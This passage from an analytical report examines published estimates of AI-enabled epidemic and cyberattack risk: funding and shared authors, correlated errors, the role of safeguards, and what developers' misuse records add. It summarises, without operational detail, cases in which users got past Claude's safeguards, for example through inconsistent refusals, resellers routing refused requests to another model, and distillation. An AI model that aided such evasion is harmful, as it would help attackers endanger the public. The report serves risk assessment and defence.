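| FRI | Surveys on epidemics, help with GovAI's surveys | Open Philanthropy: $6.3 million over three years |
| SecureBio | Virology Capabilities Test | Tallinn: $254,000 (2024), $754,000 (2025) |
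| RAND | Scale of attackers, studies of biological risk | Tallinn: $1.0 million (2025), for its Technology and Security Policy Center |

Tallinn's figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). They are recommendations, so some of the grants may not have gone ahead. Of GovAI's $756,000 in 2025, $696,000 is a pledge to match other donors' gifts. Matching is meant to make recipients more independent.

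The $4.4 million for GovAI is the sum of four grants in Open Philanthropy's database. Open Philanthropy says its money for FRI supports forecasting that improves public policy and reduces existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). None of these amounts is a full budget, so they do not show how much any of the five depends on either donor.

SaferAI says it cannot publish a detailed list of its funders. According to Manifund, a website for charitable grants, the funders include institutions and private donors from the wider AI safety field. Adam Gleave gave SaferAI most of the $125,000 he had left to distribute through Manifund. He praised its progress since 2023 but worried that rapid growth would strain its inexperienced leaders. SaferAI's head of research, Malcolm Murray, has worked in risk management for more than ten years. Its founder, Siméon Campos, took no salary as executive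 director and lived on other grants.

Twenty people wrote SaferAI's report on cyberattacks, nine of them as SaferAI staff. The others came from organisations such as Cisco, RAND, Harvard and the Alan Turing Institute. GovAI's two reports have one or two authors each.

SaferAI also has a stake in how governments regulate AI. It publishes ratings of developers' risk management, and an OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, lists its founder as a technical expert for international and European standards bodies. If regulators required numerical risk estimates, demand for methods like SaferAI's would grow. This gives SaferAI a reason to favour quantification, but not high or low estimates.

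### The same names in several estimates

Author lists and acknowledgements show how closely the work is connected:

| Person | Author or co-author of | Acknowledged in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luca Righetti | GovAI's epidemic and worm estimates, FRI's 2025 survey | SaferAI's method paper |
| John Halstead | GovAI's worm estimate | GovAI's epidemic estimate, SaferAI's method paper |
| Omer Nevo | SaferAI's cyber models | SaferAI's method paper, GovAI's worm estimate |
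| Seth Donoughe | Virology Capabilities Test, FRI's 2025 survey | GovAI's epidemic estimate |
| James Black and Ezra Karger | FRI's 2025 survey | GovAI's epidemic estimate |
| Matthew van der Merwe | None of these | Both GovAI estimates, SaferAI's method paper |
| Holden Karnofsky | None of these | Both GovAI estimates |

Nevo works for Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, so he connects both GovAI estimates to a major funder and to a developer. The acknowledgements list most outside advisers without their employers, so a reader who did not recognise the names would miss such connections.

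An acknowledgement does not show that someone influenced the result, or even agreed with it, since it is good practice to consult people with strong and differing views. Righetti, for example, thanks Roger Brent of RAND, who thinks that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

Shared inputs matter more than shared advisers because they affect the numbers directly. Righetti used the survey by Williams and colleagues, which he co-wrote, to set some parameters in his epidemic model. The cyber estimate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from a worldwide total that Righetti and Halstead produced with Kamile Lukosiute, another adviser on SaferAI's method paper. SaferAI's cyber models and GovAI's worm model both use RAND's scale of attackers.

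The evidence on AI's virology skills overlaps in the same way. The reference list of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) credits the Virology Capabilities Test to nine people. Two of them, Donoughe and Jon Sanders, also co-wrote the FRI survey that used the test as a condition. A third, Lennart Justen, wrote the study that tracked how quickly AI models improved on it. If the test misrepresented laboratory skill, both the survey and the study would be affected.

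### What three overlapping estimates are worth

Suppose three teams estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. All three rely on the same survey, which shifts their estimates by 20 in the same direction, either up or down. Each team also makes its own error of 20, up or down. Both directions are equally likely for each error, and the errors are independent.

| | Typical error (standard deviation) |
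| --- | --- |
| One team | 28 |
| Average of three teams that share a survey | 23 |
| Average of three teams that each use a separate survey | 16 |

Averaging reduces the separate errors because some of them cancel out. It does nothing about the error in the shared survey.

For *n* equally accurate estimates, with a correlation of *ρ* between the errors of each pair, the average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

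*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In the example, the survey accounts for half the variance of each team's error, so *ρ* is 0.5. The three estimates are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 independent ones. Adding more teams that use the same survey would hardly help, since a hundred estimates would be equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

Shared errors are also hard to notice, because the three teams' estimates differ only because of their separate errors. Someone who judged the accuracy of the average from those differences would expect it to be off by about 12, but the typical error is 23.

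Halstead and Righetti argue that combining many people's forecasts tends to cancel both random and systematic errors. This works only for biases that differ from person to person, not for those everyone shares. The researchers held a second round of their survey partly so that respondents could take account of an Anthropic report on the misuse of its models, which gave everyone newer information but from a single source.

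The epidemic estimates are the clearest real example of estimates that are not independent. Righetti's baseline is 0.15% a year, his reviewers' median is 0.1%, and FRI's 2025 survey gave 0.3%. But the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures, and he had used the survey. If the correlation between the errors were 0.7, the three estimates would provide only as much information as 1.25 independent ones. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and readers cannot work it out from the published figures because a shared error moves all three together.

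SaferAI's and GovAI's cyber estimates cover different kinds of attack, so they cannot confirm each other in this way. They could still both be wrong for the same reason, such as tests that understate what AI models can do. In SaferAI's method paper, Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of tests understating capabilities would matter more than any other parameter if modellers included it.

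They also acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. To find such errors, SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before the results of new uplift trials come out. One of its ransomware models already predicts that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each criminal group will launch many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. Others could check this prediction, and the result would be more useful than another panel drawn from the same circle. Active Site's laboratory trial has already provided a similar check on the epidemic forecasts.

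### Why the pool is small

Modellers keep consulting the same people partly because few others are qualified. A good participant knows how attacks work in practice, understands what AI can do and can express an uncertain judgement as a probability. Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse for biological risks than for cyberattacks, because biology has less in common with AI than cybersecurity does.

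Many qualified people also decline to take part, including most of those SaferAI and FRI approached. The work can take many hours over several weeks, and the pay may not make up for it. GovAI paid the participants in its worm survey, but only half as many experts answered the second round as the first.

When few strangers accept invitations to take part, researchers turn to people they know. Halstead and Righetti warn that the worm survey may be biased because it included people who had reviewed their drafts.

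Secrecy shrinks the pool further. A Delphi study depends on participants exchanging reasons, so classified knowledge is of limited use in one. An intelligence official with private data on attackers' intent could give a number without explaining it, but the other participants could not judge whether to move their own estimates towards it.

People with recent practical knowledge often have commercial ties. Nevo's work for Irregular gives him experience most academics lack in testing AI models. SecureBio also tests models for developers. It advised on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) with Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. Excluding everyone with such ties would make the panels more independent but less informed.

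### Whether funding affects the findings

Philanthropic money could favour researchers who already worry about AI. Open Philanthropy lists its grants to GovAI under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and an organisation that found those risks negligible would have a weaker case for its next grant. This bias could arise without anyone pressuring researchers, because people who believe the danger is real are more likely to spend years estimating it, and donors who share that belief are more likely to fund them.

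Developers' money could have the opposite effect, because a tester might lose a client by reporting inconvenient findings. Researchers employed by developers have a similar interest. Four of the 13 people who wrote the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues worked for Cohere or Mistral, both of which would benefit from lighter regulation.

The record does not clearly support either suspicion. FRI, which has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, published the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, in which the median estimate of epidemic risk fell after the laboratory trial. Open Philanthropy also gave FRI $150,000 for a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI. Nine of the sceptical review's authors worked at universities or independent institutes, and the laboratory trial later supported the review's argument that help with planning is not enough. SecureBio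 has publicly criticised developers for deciding what outside testers examine.

None of these examples shows that funding changed a result, but they cannot rule out a subtle effect either. A better test would compare estimates of the same risk from teams with different kinds of funding. GovAI's and FRI's epidemic estimates cannot be used for this because Open Philanthropy has funded both organisations.

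Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, a developer, and also funds organisations that scrutinise developers. He relies on advisers to recommend grants, and they do not always agree. In 2025, a group of three advisers recommended $307,000 of SaferAI's $311,000, while the main group of six recommended nothing for it. The smaller group included the blogger Mowshowitz, who had also helped to recommend grants in 2024.

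Organisations can also have an interest in a particular remedy. SecureBio is the charity that receives funds for SecureDNA, a project that screens orders for synthetic DNA. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, about twice what it recommended for SecureBio itself. Two people who co-wrote SecureBio's virology test also co-wrote the FRI survey, in which experts judged that such screening, together with safeguards on AI models, would remove most of the added epidemic risk. The survey's authors chose which countermeasures to ask the experts about.

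Disclosure and internal rules can reduce some of these problems. GovAI sends its reports through double-blind peer review, and SecureBio discloses whether a developer paid for its work. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, goes further by limiting revenue from commercial AI developers to 10% of its total, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Such a limit does not reduce dependence on a single philanthropist, but matching pledges such as GovAI's might, if the donors they attract do not all share Tallinn's views.

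## Which terms of an estimate need the developer's internal evidence

A new team of outside modellers with separate funding and different experts would still lack the developer's internal evidence. This matters less for the terms in a risk model that AI companies know little about.

### Who holds the best evidence

The table gives the width of each published range as the upper end divided by the lower end. The epidemic ranges are 90% intervals from Righetti, and the worm range comes from the limits that Halstead and Righetti set for the damage from one attack.

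| Term | Who has the best evidence | Width of the published range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attackers | Public statistics for people with scientific training, police and intelligence agencies for criminal groups | 4 to 10 times (people with the means to try making a virus) |
| Intent | Probably governments | 100 times (share who would try in a year) |
| Attempts | Police, security companies and developers, each for a part | None of its own, since both GovAI models count attempts under intent |
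| AI capability | Developers, and government institutes that test models without safeguards | 24 times (people able to make a virus with AI's help) |
| Safeguard effectiveness | Developers | None, since both GovAI models assume no safeguards |
| Damage | The historical record | 100 times (deaths in an epidemic), 15 or 150 times (cost of a worm) |

The width of a range does not always reflect the quality of the evidence. Righetti gives the evidence on deaths a high rating because there is a lot of data on natural pandemics, but his range is wide because epidemics differ enormously in size, which more data would not change. He gives the evidence on whether an attack becomes an epidemic a low rating, although his interval for it, 10% to 40%, is one of the narrowest. In the survey he used, experts and superforecasters split into two camps over whether a suitable virus exists.

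For intent, even a hundredfold range may be too narrow. Righetti tried several methods. One multiplies the number of people who hold certain extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who turn violent, which gives a lower bound of 0.00002 to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. The survey answers for science graduates range from 0.01 to 100 per million. Governments may know more, but their records have gaps too. According to an FBI document that Righetti quotes, American state and local authorities do not have to report ideologically motivated crimes they have stopped.

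### Safeguards compared with intent and damage

Righetti's epidemic model can show how much the missing safeguard term matters. His central estimates are 2,000 deaths a year without further AI progress and 14,000 with AI that passes his laboratory and planning thresholds and has no safeguards. If safeguards stop a share *s* of the misuse, and the people they stop are as dangerous as they would be at baseline, then

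*expected deaths per year = 2,000 + 12,000 × (1 − s)*

The values of *s* below are assumptions. Intent and damage vary over Righetti's published ranges. For biology PhDs and science graduates, the range for intent runs from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times that estimate, and the example uses the same spread for everyone. The range for deaths in an epidemic, 100,000 to 10 million, also runs from a tenth of its median to ten times the median. The last two columns therefore apply to a change in either intent or damage.

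| Share of misuse stopped (assumed) | Total deaths a year | Deaths added by AI | Added deaths, intent or damage at the low end | Added deaths, intent or damage at the high end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 14,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| 50% | 8,000 | 6,000 | 600 | 60,000 |
| 90% | 3,200 | 1,200 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 99% | 2,120 | 120 | 12 | 1,200 |

Intent and damage affect total deaths far more than safeguards do. Raising safeguard effectiveness from zero to 99% lowers the total by a factor of 6.6, and even perfect safeguards could not bring it below the baseline of 2,000. Moving either intent or damage across its range changes the total by a factor of 100.

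Safeguards affect the number of deaths AI adds as much as either of the other two terms does. Raising their effectiveness from 90% to 99% cuts the added deaths by nine-tenths, about the same proportion as raising it from 0% to 90%. An outsider who knows only that a company's safeguards are "good" could easily be wrong about the added deaths by a factor of ten.

These figures are rough because Righetti's results are medians of a simulation, and medians do not add up exactly. Changing everyone's intent at once also exaggerates its effect, because his simulation seems to draw a separate value for each group, so that high and low values partly offset each other. The top of his interval for the yearly chance of an attack by biology PhDs is 300 times the bottom, compared with 80 times for all three groups together.

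### Where outsiders can keep up with developers

Outsiders can estimate the level of risk almost as well as developers can, because the widest ranges concern terrorists and epidemics, which AI companies cannot observe much better than anyone else. Suppose a developer knows exactly what share of misuse its safeguards stop, but has only the published ranges for intent and damage. If these two are independent and lognormal, the developer's 90% interval for added deaths still runs from 1/26 of its central estimate to 26 times that estimate. For an outsider who knows only that safeguards stop between 0% and 99% of misuse, the interval runs from roughly 1/54 of the central estimate to 54 times it. Both intervals are too wide to distinguish a minor risk from a very serious one.

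The answers from Righetti's eleven reviewers also show that most of the uncertainty comes after the steps that testing an AI model could help estimate. Their typical interval covers one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

The argument fails when comparing one model with another. Suppose one model enables 11% of science graduates to make a virus and its successor enables 16%. With the values from Righetti's chapter on parameters, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from about 1.1% to 1.4%, an increase of a little over a quarter. An error in the estimate of intent cancels out of this ratio. The comparison depends on the difference between 11% and 16%, which the developer can try to measure before release. Outsiders who test the public version may see only refusals.

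It fails for safeguard breakdowns too. If safeguards that normally block 99% of misuse stop working, the added risk becomes 100 times as high, whatever the true level of intent. One month without them would raise the year's added deaths from 120 to about 1,110, if attackers could get the help they needed within that month. A modeller with no record of outages would miss most of that year's added risk, however much they knew about terrorism.

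A company deciding whether to release a model, or how quickly to fix a filter, mostly needs comparisons of this kind.

Developers may not know their own value of *s*, though, as the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors showed. The figures they can measure most easily also differ from the one a risk model needs. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat intelligence report, describes an Iranian actor who was building software to spy on people. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent in other sessions and the actor still got useful help. A 90% refusal rate therefore does not mean that safeguards stop 90% of misuse.

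People blocked by one company may also turn to another company's model. In one of the biological cases, a service that resold access to AI models used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Suppose Anthropic's safeguards stop 90% of misuse on Claude, but half of the blocked attackers get equally good help from another model. Then only 45% of the misuse is stopped, and the added deaths in the example are 6,600 instead of 1,200. A modeller would need evidence from several developers to estimate this effect, and no single developer has all of it.

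### What usage records add on intent and attempts

Developers can see what people ask their models to do, which gives them evidence about attackers that even governments may lack. For fraud, these records can come close to a count of attempts. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to pose as real people. Within two weeks, over 4,700 invented personas held conversations with at least 25,000 users. A modeller could use such a figure to estimate how many people one group can reach, although Anthropic's report does not give a figure for the users' losses.

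The records also show that in one data theft, the attackers went from first access to copying data in bulk within hours. Faster attacks leave time for more attempts per group, a factor that SaferAI's simulated experts never ranked as the most important. But the report gives no comparable time for the same attackers without AI, so it does not show how many more attacks AI would let them make.

For biology, Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of possible weapons-related misuse of its own platform. Its five cases involve working scientists, several with links to state programmes, who used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the company notes that many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme did not know its purpose. In a separate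 search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These cases cannot provide a value for the intent term in Righetti's model, because the model covers lone attackers and excludes state programmes. They are more useful for thinking about safeguards. In one case, the filters limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave little help. In the two toxin cases, the filter let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. A single value of *s* for all biological misuse would hide this difference.

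Developers could do much more to pin down the intent term by publishing how many serious attempts they detect each year. Righetti's central values imply about five such attempts a year worldwide once AI passes his thresholds, nearly all of them by people who would fail. Suppose a fifth of these people used one developer's models and the developer recognised half of them. It would find about one attempt every two years, with a 59% chance of finding none in a given year. If intent were ten times higher, that chance would be only 0.5%. A year without a case would therefore be more than 100 times as likely under the central estimate as under the high one.

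The result depends heavily on what share of attackers the developer recognises. If it recognised one in fifty, a year without a case would favour the central estimate by only 1.2 to 1. Outsiders would therefore also need the detection rate to use such a count. The developer could estimate that rate by having testers pose as attackers.

### Counting banned accounts

There is more data on cyberattacks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

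Better detection may explain part of this apparent growth in the threat, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the sample does not show how common misuse is. A higher score does not mean that an attack is more likely to succeed. The score adds its three parts, whereas a risk model multiplies its factors. Someone who accidentally produces a dangerous tool and has no wish to use it can get a substantial score, but a risk model with intent set to zero would give zero expected harm. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but a modeller cannot use the result as a probability.

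The underlying observations are more useful, because modellers can check their assumptions about attackers against them. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. In Anthropic's data, the final-damage stage makes up only 2.8% of recorded activity, and only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between computers inside a network. Most asked for help with preparation. This suggests that modellers should ask how often attackers use AI at each stage as well as how much it could help them. The simulated experts could still be right, since rare help can be valuable and Claude may have refused more of the requests for help with later stages.

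Outside models also sort attackers by skill and resources. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. If that holds beyond their sample, a model built on the assumption that AI makes skilled attackers much more dangerous than unskilled ones may divide the risk wrongly between them.

Counting accounts is a poor way to count attackers. One account in the biological cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, and the Iranian actor who built spying software used accounts in 16 organisations. After Anthropic banned the service that sent refused requests to a competitor, its operator returned within days. Some customers reach Claude through services that keep no data, so Anthropic has little to examine.

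Anthropic sees even less of what happens on other companies' models, and nothing of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. In one of its cases, a developer used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system runs on a local model, so banning the account did not stop it. Anthropic also accuses Chinese AI companies of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Models trained this way can acquire some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and their users do not appear in Anthropic's records.

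Attackers who expect a company to detect them have the most reason to use these alternatives. A fall in misuse on Claude could therefore mean that fewer people are attacking or that more attackers have switched to other tools. Only one misuse case in the September report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models. Good safeguards could explain this, but so could restricted access or misuse that Anthropic did not detect.

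### Checking estimates against what happens

Estimates of yearly cyber losses can face a real test. A forecaster names a published series in advance, such as the losses that the FBI records for one type of crime, and gives a 90% interval for next year. Over many types of crime and several years, about nine in ten of the intervals should contain the result. For yes-or-no events, a common measure is the Brier score:

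*score = (forecast probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better.

We learn almost nothing from scoring forecasts of rare epidemics against outcomes. After a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.15% gets a Brier score of 0.000002 and a forecast of 1.0% gets 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of 0. It would take about 350 years without an epidemic to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by about 7 to 1, but only if investigators could establish that a lone attacker had caused it.

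Major computer worms are somewhere in between. In GovAI's survey, the median expert gave a 12% chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 at baseline and 41% if AI met the survey's condition. About eight years without such an attack would favour 12% over 41% by 20 to 1, provided the true annual chance stayed the same, which is unlikely when AI changes so quickly.

The survey's baseline scenario assumes no AI progress after 2025, but AI has improved since then. The other scenario assumes a condition that AI has not clearly met. Losses from 2026 therefore cannot properly be used to score either forecast. Future surveys could avoid this problem by also asking for an unconditional forecast, in which respondents allow for whatever progress they expect.

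Even a good record on total losses would not confirm an estimate of uplift, because nobody observes the same year without AI. If the invented extortion groups caused $60 million in damage, that total would be equally consistent with AI having tripled the damage from $20 million and with the damage having risen for other reasons.

Linking developers' records to victims' losses could show how often attacks with AI succeed and what they cost. In a small step in this direction, Guru and colleagues contributed some of their results to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. To estimate uplift, researchers would also need data on similar attacks without AI, and would have to account for the possibility that more capable criminals adopt AI first.

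Intermediate results have provided the clearest tests so far. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and they overestimated how much it would help novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. Halstead and Righetti now call their respondents' dates for AI-assisted exploit development conservative. They also gave less weight to the survey's baseline estimates of yearly worm damage because these were $10–15 billion, compared with a historical average of about $1 billion.

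Developers could make more of these tests possible by releasing results that outsiders have publicly forecast, such as how many serious jailbreaks testers will find in the next six months or what share of banned accounts will get a high risk score. This would test outsiders within months on the terms they know least about, but it would not show whether their estimates of intent or damage are right.
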